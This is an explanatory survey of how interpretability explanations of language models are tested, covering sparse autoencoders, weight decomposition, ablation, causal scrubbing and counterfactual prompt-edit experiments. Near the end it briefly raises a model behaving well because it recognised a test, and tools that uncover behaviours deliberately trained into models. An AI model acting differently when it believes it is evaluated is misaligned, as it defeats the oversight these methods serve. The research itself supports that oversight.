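The Alignment Research Center also does not require an explanation to give a rule that a person can use. Its explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, since an algorithm will read them. The center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* presents this as a reason for optimism, because finding any explanation should be easier than finding one that humans can follow.

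An explanation can even be longer than the system it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a fixed rule that fits into perhaps 200 bits. But some regularity in the cells' behaviour might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which an explanation would have to describe. By Kolmogorov complexity, the 200-bit rule would be the better explanation, since a short program can generate everything that happens on the grid, but one has to run that program to learn anything from it.

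We should minimise an explanation's length only if we also limit the time it takes to get a prediction. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, discusses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, and they fit into a short program, but that program takes as long to run as the original training. The researcher suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He also admits that the center has not yet fully understood any non-trivial problem of this kind.

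A person working by hand for a few minutes is at the far end of such a series and can use only very quick rules. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the forty-term rule has a much lower description length, but someone applying the rule by hand may still do better with six terms, even though one prediction in ten will be wrong.

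## When can a behaviour be divided into parts?

An explanation of a network can be too long to understand all at once but still usable in parts, just as a forty-term rule is easier to apply by hand if its terms come in groups that make sense on their own. The decomposition must include parts that a person can study separately, a rule for recombining them, and the remainder, which is the difference between the recombined parts and the original. With an itemised receipt, for example, one can check each price by itself, add the prices, and compare the sum with the amount charged.

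Researchers have to choose the units into which they divide a network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual candidates. Neurons and attention heads are already present in the network, and researchers can test them one by one. But a feature that means something to a person often corresponds to a direction that mixes many neurons, and finding such directions takes an extra tool, such as a sparse autoencoder. The paper describes autoencoders as correlational. Training one involves no intervention, so researchers still have to check whether its features affect the output.

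### Dividing activations into features

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a strength z and approximates activations x as x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + S(z).

The first term penalises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and S penalises the use of many features. In the JumpReLU design, S is λ times the number of non-zero strengths, so each active feature adds λ to the penalty. The TopK design has no such penalty because it keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In both designs the parts recombine by addition, and the remainder is x − x̂.

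*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the residual for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, on text from a collection of captioned images. With a dictionary of 8,192 features, the residual was 0.28 with 32 active features, 0.24 with 64 and 0.22 with 128. Quadrupling the number of active features therefore removed less than a quarter of the residual.

A reconstruction can be perfect even if its parts don't make sense separately. Suppose the activations vary only along one direction v, so that x = av for some number a. A dictionary containing v and −v can rebuild every x with a single active feature. Another dictionary could use two features that each point 80 degrees away from v, on opposite sides. Their sideways parts cancel when added, so this reconstruction is also perfect, but neither feature has a sensible interpretation without the other. Removing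 both features leaves a squared error of a², while removing only one leaves about 8.3a², because the other's sideways part is no longer cancelled.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this construction to prove that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can rebuild such data with no error, including pairs in which one autoencoder's active features are nearly at right angles to the other's. If k is at least 2, the objective does not penalise a second active feature, so it does not favour the simpler dictionary. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together. If every question in a dataset that mentions a hint is also polite, one feature for "polite hint" will rebuild the activations as well as two separate features would.

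A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to imitate the calculation done by one of the network's MLPs. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output M(x), so the error term becomes ‖M(x) − T(x)‖², where T(x) is the sum of the transcoder's active features. A limit on the number of active features again keeps the sum short. The features now describe steps from one set of activations to the next. But the transcoder is a different function from the MLP, so it can be hard to tell which of the network's weights carry out a given step.

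### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights themselves. Half of the eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The team writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a leftover,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece reads how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another direction, u. A second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. To test these importances, the researchers multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1 and run the network again. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays as it is, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. If the importances are right, the output should hardly change, whichever combination of multipliers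 is used.

The training objective adds up five penalties with adjustable weights:

L = β₁D_adv + β₂D_rand + β₃Σgᵖ + β₄F + β₅‖Δ‖².

Both D terms measure how far the output probabilities move from the original network's. D_rand uses random multipliers, and D_adv uses multipliers found by searching for those that move the probabilities furthest. The third term penalises importance, so that few pieces count as necessary on any one token. F adds a further penalty for pieces that are important on many tokens, which discourages a single piece from serving several unrelated functions. The last term keeps the leftover small.

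Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token. The table shows how well the network predicts text when they remove various pieces. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training run that the network took to reach the same loss.

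| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Most of the increase in loss comes from removing pieces that the method had marked as unimportant, and little comes from the leftover Δ. The loss rises by 0.23, which makes the network about as good as it was after an eighth of its training. A small increase in loss can correspond to a large share of training because the loss falls slowly late in a run. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by an autoencoder with 16 million features. They warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

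The search for damaging multipliers is a harder test. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gave a divergence of 67.2. The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to a 160-step search, but argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

The weight pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting parts. But the transcoders were trained in the standard way, to match activations layer by layer, while the weight method trains on the final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods with matching objectives, theirs no longer had a clear advantage, although it did better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it had not been trained for.

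The difference was clearer when the number of available parts increased. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features, often by replacing a broad feature with several narrow ones. The weight method still used only around 6,500 to 7,000 pieces as the number available grew eightfold. A stable count is what one would hope to see if the pieces are part of the network rather than products of the tool. It is evidence against needless splitting, but it doesn't show that this is the only reasonable division.

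### Dividing the output

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, keep the network's existing units and divide its output among them. For a given input, let f(C) be the output after ablating a set C of components. They approximate it by giving every component i a score wᵢ and adding up the scores of those that remain:

f(C) ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over all components not in C.

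The method finds the scores by ablating thousands of random sets and choosing the b and w values that minimise the total squared difference between the two sides. This objective has no penalty for the number of components, so each input gets a full list of scores, most of which a reader will never look at.

For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 rows of weights. Shah and colleagues ran 200,000 random ablations for each of 1,000 short stories, removing 2.5% of the rows each time. Their predictions for new random ablations of the same size had an average correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlation was 0.66. Squaring these correlations gives about 72% and 44% of variance explained, which is impressive for a formula that leaves out all interactions between components. But correlation is a lenient measure,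 because predictions that were always double the true effect would still have a correlation of 1.

A simpler way to find the scores is to ablate one component at a time and record the change, but a component's effect when ablated alone was a poor guide to its effect when others were missing too. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, scores from single ablations had a correlation of only 0.34 with the effect of ablating 5% of the components together, compared with 0.65 for scores from the regression.

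### Why the parts may not add up

Suppose an output is 1 if part A or part B is on and 0 if both are off. When both are on, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to 0. Ablating one part at a time therefore gives each a score of 0, even though together they account for the entire output. Two interchangeable attention heads behave this way.

A part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average effect of removing that part across every possible order of removing all the parts. Removing A first has an effect of 0 and removing it second has an effect of 1, so its Shapley value is 1/2, as is B's.

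| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by single ablations | Drop predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they give the wrong effect for each single ablation. No pair of scores can match every row, because both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 1.

Regression gives a different answer again. If researchers remove A and B independently, each with probability p, the best-fitting score for each part is p, because A matters only when B is missing, which happens in a fraction p of the trials. Removing parts 5% of the time gives A a score of 0.05, and removing them half the time gives it 0.5. A's score therefore depends partly on how often the researchers choose to remove parts. Shah and colleagues found that their scores predicted best when they removed about the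 same fraction of components in testing as in fitting. In a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they removed 15% of the components instead of 10%.

We can fix the formula by adding an interaction term. If a and b are 1 when the parts are on and 0 when they are off, the output is exactly a + b − ab. This is still short for two parts, but 64,512 components form about 2.1 billion pairs. A decomposition stays simple only if nearly all of those interactions are negligible, or if the researcher can treat the redundant parts as one.

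Language models contain redundancy of this kind. In the GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing between two names, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported backup heads that take over when someone ablates the heads that normally supply the name. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right name's score, and a later head, which usually adds nothing, adds 1.4 once the first is gone. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 0.6, so the effect of removing the head is smaller than its contribution in the ordinary run. A researcher can measure the contribution alone by holding the later heads at their ordinary activations during the ablation. Some of the later head's response may also be a reaction to abnormal input, since ablation pushes activations outside their usual range, as Shah and colleagues note.

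Whether parts add up can also depend on how one measures the output. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model predicts the closing bracket in "<u,v>". The model gave it a probability of 0.547. Ablating one piece of the weights lowered this to 0.158, ablating another lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The same four probabilities give three different pictures:

| Measure of the output | Drop, first piece | Drop, second piece | Sum of the two | Drop, both pieces |
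|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Log-probability, in bits | 1.79 | 1.17 | 2.96 | 3.57 |
| Log-odds, in bits | 2.69 | 1.91 | 4.60 | 4.65 |

Measured in probability, the pieces seem to overlap, and adding their effects would predict a probability below zero. Measured in log-probability, they seem to reinforce each other. Measured in log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of the bracket, their effects add up almost exactly. This close match may be luck, since it comes from one prompt and one pair of pieces. Even so, a claim that two parts interact means little unless the researcher specifies the scale. Shah and colleagues use the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. With only two possible answers, this is the same as the log-odds, which may help explain why their sums work as well as they do.

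The weight method deals with redundancy by testing combinations. It can't mark both A and B as unimportant, because the search would then remove both and the output would change. It can mark A as important and B as unimportant, or the reverse. Both options pass every test and score the same, so the objective doesn't determine which part the explanation should mention.

Bushnaq and colleagues show how much this kind of testing changes an explanation. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for a small set of pieces that could produce this word with everything else removed, and found six that form two readable pathways. One carries information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb. The six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also work for "The lady lost". But when the researchers searched for the worst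 combination of removed pieces to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such combinations had 150 pieces, and it gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same search.

The six-piece explanation is suspect even without the attack, because it produces a probability of 0.895 when it should produce 0.586. It leaves out whatever lowers the model's probability. The attack is harder to interpret because it mixes pieces in ways that never occur when the network runs normally, so the collapse it causes doesn't prove that all 150 pieces matter in ordinary use. The six pieces probably describe the main pathways fairly well, but not the whole computation.

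### Is the remainder just noise?

An autoencoder's error is deterministic, since the same text always produces the same activations and the same reconstruction. But it might still be patternless for practical purposes, like the many small interactions that a heuristic explanation treats as unrelated. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on language models from Google and Meta in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear map from the activations x to the error x − x̂ on 150,000 examples and applied it to 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, the map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. A similar fit for the size of the error typically predicted 70% to 95%. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

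Missing features can explain part of this pattern. If the dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, where a linear map can find it, and a larger dictionary may learn it. Engels and colleagues therefore studied the nonlinear error, which is what remains after subtracting the linear prediction. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. They also trained new autoencoders on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest and come from splitting the error of a single autoencoder, but they suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer features left to learn.

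When Engels and colleagues put the autoencoder's reconstructions back into the network, both the linear and the nonlinear error worsened its predictions, roughly in proportion to their size. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part. They also describe a dispute about how damaging autoencoder errors are. Wes Gurnee had found that these errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size, but in later studies the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another.

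Sparsity itself may cause some of the remainder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations that contain one strong signal plus variation spread evenly over many directions. An autoencoder limited to K features captures at most roughly K log n / n of the variation spread over n directions. With 50 features and 4,000 directions, this is about 10%. The autoencoder easily finds the strong signal, but it systematically omits information that the network spreads over many directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats such dense variation as a proposed explanation of the remainder, not as something researchers have identified in trained models.

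Structured error counts against an explanation because it shows there was more to explain and makes averages misleading. Suppose an autoencoder leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on average across 1,000 equally variable tokens. The unexplained share could be about 10% on every token, or it could be 5% on 900 tokens and 55% on the other 100. In the second case, anyone studying a behaviour that depends on those 100 tokens would be working with less than half of what the network represents there. The unexplained part also needs a stated unit. Researchers who build circuits from features often add "error nodes" to carry the unexplained part of the activations, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that the share of influence passing through these nodes is not interchangeable with the share of variance unexplained.

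Adding the linear map to the autoencoder would shrink the remainder, and Engels and colleagues suggest a more compact version of this idea for future designs. But for 3,000 activations, the full map has nine million entries and no parts that a person could read separately, so adding it would not make the network easier to understand.

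## Does the explanation predict the effect of a change?

An explanation can be short, divide neatly into parts and fit every answer a model has given, yet wrongly predict what the model would do under other conditions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a story about two shows chosen from a list of fourteen. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 of its responses. Its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason, but the show was also first on the list. Both explanations fit all 30 responses and would fit 3,000 more like them. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was as popular as before, so its position must have mattered more.

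### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to interpretability in *Position*. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. The paper's running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. At the first level, association, the question is whether certain activations correlate with refusal. At the second, intervention, it is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. At the third, counterfactuals, it is whether a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with.

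Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 prompts, and a neuron is on for 90 of the refused prompts and 10 of the others. In one network, the neuron causes refusals. In another, an earlier component detects talk of weapons and separately triggers both the neuron and the refusal. The two networks produce identical records, and the neuron predicts refusal equally well in both. But if researchers switch the neuron off for every prompt, the refusal rate falls to 10% in the first network and stays at 50% in the second.

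The average effect of an intervention also doesn't show what happened in each case. If an ablation lowers the number of refusals from 80 to 50 out of 100 prompts, it may have only turned 30 refusals into compliance, or it may have turned 50 refusals into compliance and 20 compliant answers into refusals. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when researchers can run the intervention in question. Unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change to one activation and compare the two sets of probabilities exactly.

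Predicting the effect of a change is harder when answers are sampled. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.7 when a prompt contains a hint and 0.4 when it doesn't, and it has just said yes to a prompt with the hint. The chance that it would have said no without the hint depends on how the computer samples the answer. The computer might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and answer yes if the number is below the model's probability. If the same number would have come up without the hint, the chance of a no is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. If the computer would have drawn a new number, the chance is 60%. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, criticises an existing method of generating such counterfactuals because it assumes a particular implementation of sampling. Claims about rates avoid this problem, since the rate of yes answers falls from 70% to 40% either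 way.

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their level of evidence allows. For example, researchers may have only associational evidence when they present a sparse autoencoder's features as the network's own concepts. A written label for a feature may predict when the feature is active without showing that the feature affects anything. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but it shows only what that kind of ablation does on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity being estimated. Instead of "this direction controls refusal", a researcher could write "setting this direction to its average value lowers the refusal rate on these 500 prompts by 30 points", which someone else can check.

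### Swapping values inside a network

A stricter test is to use a proposed algorithm to predict the results of many interventions. Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers perfectly, using three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers to get S1, then adds the third. A researcher suspects that L3 holds S1.

For the input (1, 3, 5), S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), S1 is 9 and the output is 15. The researcher runs the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but replaces S1 with the 9 from the other input, which gives 9 + 5 = 14. The matching change in the network is to run it on (1, 3, 5) with L3 patched from the run on (4, 5, 6). If the network also outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds S1. The double swap is an interchange intervention. Repeating it with many pairs of a base input b and a source input s gives the interchange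 intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs for which the network's output with L3 from s equals the algorithm's output with S1 from s) / (all pairs tested).

A network can add perfectly and still fail this test. For example, L3 might hold only the first number, L2 the second and L1 the third. Patching L3 would then give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 instead of 14. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the patched network and the algorithm agree only when both inputs have the same second digit, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy is about 10% even though its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

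If an algorithm's variables match parts of the network under all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as a search for intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. In practice, it is hard to know which parts to test, because three hidden neurons form only seven groups but 100 neurons form about 10³⁰. A flexible enough map between activations and variables can also make a wrong algorithm pass. Stanford AI Lab also describes training a network to behave like the algorithm under these swaps. This can produce a network with a known structure, but the explanation then applies to the new network and may be false of the original.

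### Changes that should make no difference

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses an explanation to work out which activations a researcher could replace without affecting the behaviour. The researcher then replaces them with activations from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a network that checks whether brackets balance.

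In the addition network, if L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its value for (1, 3, 5) with its value for (2, 2, 7) should leave the output at 9, since both sums are 4. If L3 held only the first number, the output would change to 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. When an explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the researcher can take its activation from any input.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers and L1 holds the third. A researcher wrongly proposes that L1 and L3 each carry all three numbers, and that the output step adds the first number from L1's copy to the second and third from L3's copy. An interchange intervention that patches L3 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) should then give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, but the network outputs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. With random digits, the prediction matches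 the output for only about 7% of pairs. Causal scrubbing gives the same explanation a perfect score. It swaps a component's value only between inputs that match in everything the component carries under the explanation, which here is all three numbers. Each neuron that affects the output therefore keeps its original value, and the output can't change.

Interchange interventions on a single location can also support an explanation that causal scrubbing rejects. In a different network, L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, while L1 and L2 each hold half of the third. A researcher proposes that L1 supplies the third number and L2 is irrelevant. Patching L3 from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) gives 9 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 14, as the explanation predicts, and the prediction is correct for every other pair too. Causal scrubbing tests whether L2 is irrelevant by replacing its value. With the value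 from (4, 5, 6), the output for (1, 3, 5) changes from 9 to 9.5, so the explanation fails. Interchange interventions would also expose the mistake if the researcher patched L1, but the score for L3 alone does not reveal it.

Causal scrubbing normally compares averages, so the result depends on which quantity the researcher averages. Take the false explanation that the third number doesn't matter. For the original addition network, this allows the researcher to replace L1's value with one from a random input. The average output is 13.5 before and after, so an explanation of the average output passes. The average squared error, however, rises from 0 to 16.5. A common way to report such a result is the share of loss recovered:

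(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss).

The random loss, here 49.5, is the loss when each output is matched with the answer to a random input. The false explanation recovers (16.5 − 49.5)/(0 − 49.5), or 67%, of the loss. That score is reasonable for an explanation that covers two numbers out of three, but a reader who didn't know what was missing could easily think it was good.

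Comparing every output separately would prevent errors from cancelling out, but it would also require an explanation to account for the network's noise, including the arbitrary outputs of a network with random weights. Someone who wants to know why a model performs well on average may reasonably accept the weaker test of comparing averages, as long as the explanation is only about the average.

### One circuit, several scores

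To measure the faithfulness of a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define such an ablation:

- the size of the units, from whole attention heads to sparse features
- whether to ablate components, connections or longer branches
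- the replacement value, which may be zero, an average, random noise or an activation from another input
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to ablate parts of a normal run or restore parts of an ablated one
- whether to apply the change to the circuit or to everything outside it.

Their example options allow up to 384 combinations, though some make little sense together. In their comparison of earlier studies, no two methods made all the same choices.

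In an invented example, a model has to complete a sentence with one of two names, and its score is the natural log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The circuit contributes 3 to the score on every test prompt, and the rest of the network contributes 1. On prompts with the names swapped, the rest of the network contributes −1 because it favours the other name. The table gives the share of the full model's result that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit.

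| Replacement for the rest of the network | Score | Share of score | Share of probability | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over the test prompts | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 3 | 75% | 97% | 100% |
| Value from a prompt with the names swapped | 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% |

The circuit is the same in every row, but one could report its faithfulness as anything from 50% to 100% because the replacement methods test different things. Replacing activations with an average tests whether the circuit needs any information that varies between the prompts, while replacing them with activations from a swapped prompt tests whether the circuit can withstand evidence for the wrong name. Averages and zeros can also be unrealistic. If a neuron is always either −1 or 1, its average is 0, a value that the rest of the network never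 receives in an ordinary run. Activations from another input are individually realistic, but the combination may never occur in an ordinary run. All these scores are also averages over prompts, so they may hide large differences between prompts.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later tried to set firmer standards by introducing statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. It applied the tests to six published circuits and found that, for two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model. A formal test still requires a choice of ablation, so a faithfulness score is meaningful only together with the intervention and the measure that produced it.

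### Experiments on real conversations

Prompt interventions are simpler because anyone who can run the model can make them. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's output on changed versions of an input. Researchers first studied it with yes-or-no questions. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended it to generated text, such as news summaries and medical suggestions, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*.

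In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic and in the Anthropic Fellows Program automated such experiments with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from a collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model, typically Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it. The same model then acts as an investigator and makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses to each. A separate model answers the original question for every response. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

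In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

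Further edits made the explanation more precise. Replacing only `max` lowered the error rate from about 87% to 17%, and replacing only `min` lowered it to 7%, so the mistake mostly needs both names. The two drops total 150 points, compared with 83 points from replacing both names, so this is another behaviour whose parts don't simply add. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was 57%. Removing the surrounding program made no real difference, which is evidence against the idea that the context caused the mistake.

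The investigator's written report also shows why Karvonen and colleagues do not treat such explanations as ground truth. It lists as refuted the hypothesis that Gemma knew about the bug and kept quiet to be helpful, because the error rate was still 43% when Gemma was asked to look for bugs, even though that request halved the rate. Renaming the parameters clearly matters more, but the remaining errors don't show that the model's attention to bugs is irrelevant.

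### What 30 responses can detect

Suppose that an edit raises the rate of a behaviour from 50% to 70%, with 30 responses before and 30 after. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.7 × 0.3/30) = 0.124,

or 12.4 percentage points. The increase of 20 points is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors, and an edit with no effect would produce a change at least this large in one direction or the other roughly one time in nine. To make a 20-point increase equal to three standard errors, the researchers would need about 100 responses to each version. By contrast, the drop from 26 to 1 in the Gemma example is about 12 standard errors.

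For this reason, CHIVE's evaluation uses only clear results. Each test item is a claim that an edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard anything in between. Some labels will still be wrong. For example, an edit that truly lowers a rate from 65% to 35% has about an 11% chance of showing a measured change of 15 points or less. Repeating the experiments helps remove such cases, and about 90% of the claims passed this check.

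The fixed threshold also misses some real effects. A behaviour that occurs 30% of the time can't fall by 50 points, so a claim that an edit reduces it can't count as true, even if the edit eliminates it. All the edits in an investigation also share one baseline, which comes from the same 30 responses that drew attention to the behaviour. If the behaviour was unusually common in those responses, every comparison will exaggerate how much an edit reduced it. This exaggeration is a serious concern for small changes, but would rarely create a 50-point one.

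### Reading activations didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a network's activations. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary text. The third was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. A separate language model, the predictor, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call one of the tools up to five times. No predictor could change the prompt or the activations, since this would amount to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

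The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
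| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. Varying the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call for Opus changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The researchers also found no improvement with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, with written reasoning switched on, and with the full set of 4,433 claims before quality filtering.

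The tools did change the predictors' answers. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", though the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would have no effect. In general, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

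The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but so did the transcript. An explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictors had to use associations to answer a question about an intervention, which is the mismatch that Joshi and colleagues warn about.

Researchers sometimes defend such tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. Both models included the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are few, but the results suggest that choosing between hypotheses is harder than generating them.

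### Training models to predict themselves

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. To save money, they used 10 responses per version instead of 30, which raises the standard error in the 50% to 70% example to 21 points. The trained models did much better than the untrained ones on new investigations, including some from a different source of transcripts. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

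The improvement carried over to a task that the training data didn't target, predicting whether removing a hint would change the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change almost every time. After training, on questions where users gave their own opinion, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still produced many false positives. The larger model instead missed most of the cases where the hint had mattered.

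This is not evidence that the models can inspect their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The researchers also trained models to give full explanations. These helped weak models predict the outcomes of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

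### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proxy. Anyone who can sample from the model can answer the evaluation's questions by running the edits, without an interpretability tool. The tools matter more when no clean experiment is available, such as when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test but never mentioned it. The behaviours in the evaluation also tend to be simple mistakes or odd choices, and more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces in the activations. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

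All three tools read activations, so the result is only weak evidence about methods that analyse weights or circuits. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiments. A comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's forum post, calls the test fair but says interpretability would have a better chance in other settings. Its example is answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, where behaviour alone would reveal little.

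These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. In their summary of the paper, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses such tools in its published safety assessments, often without comparing their output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive for now.

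### Who chooses the variables?

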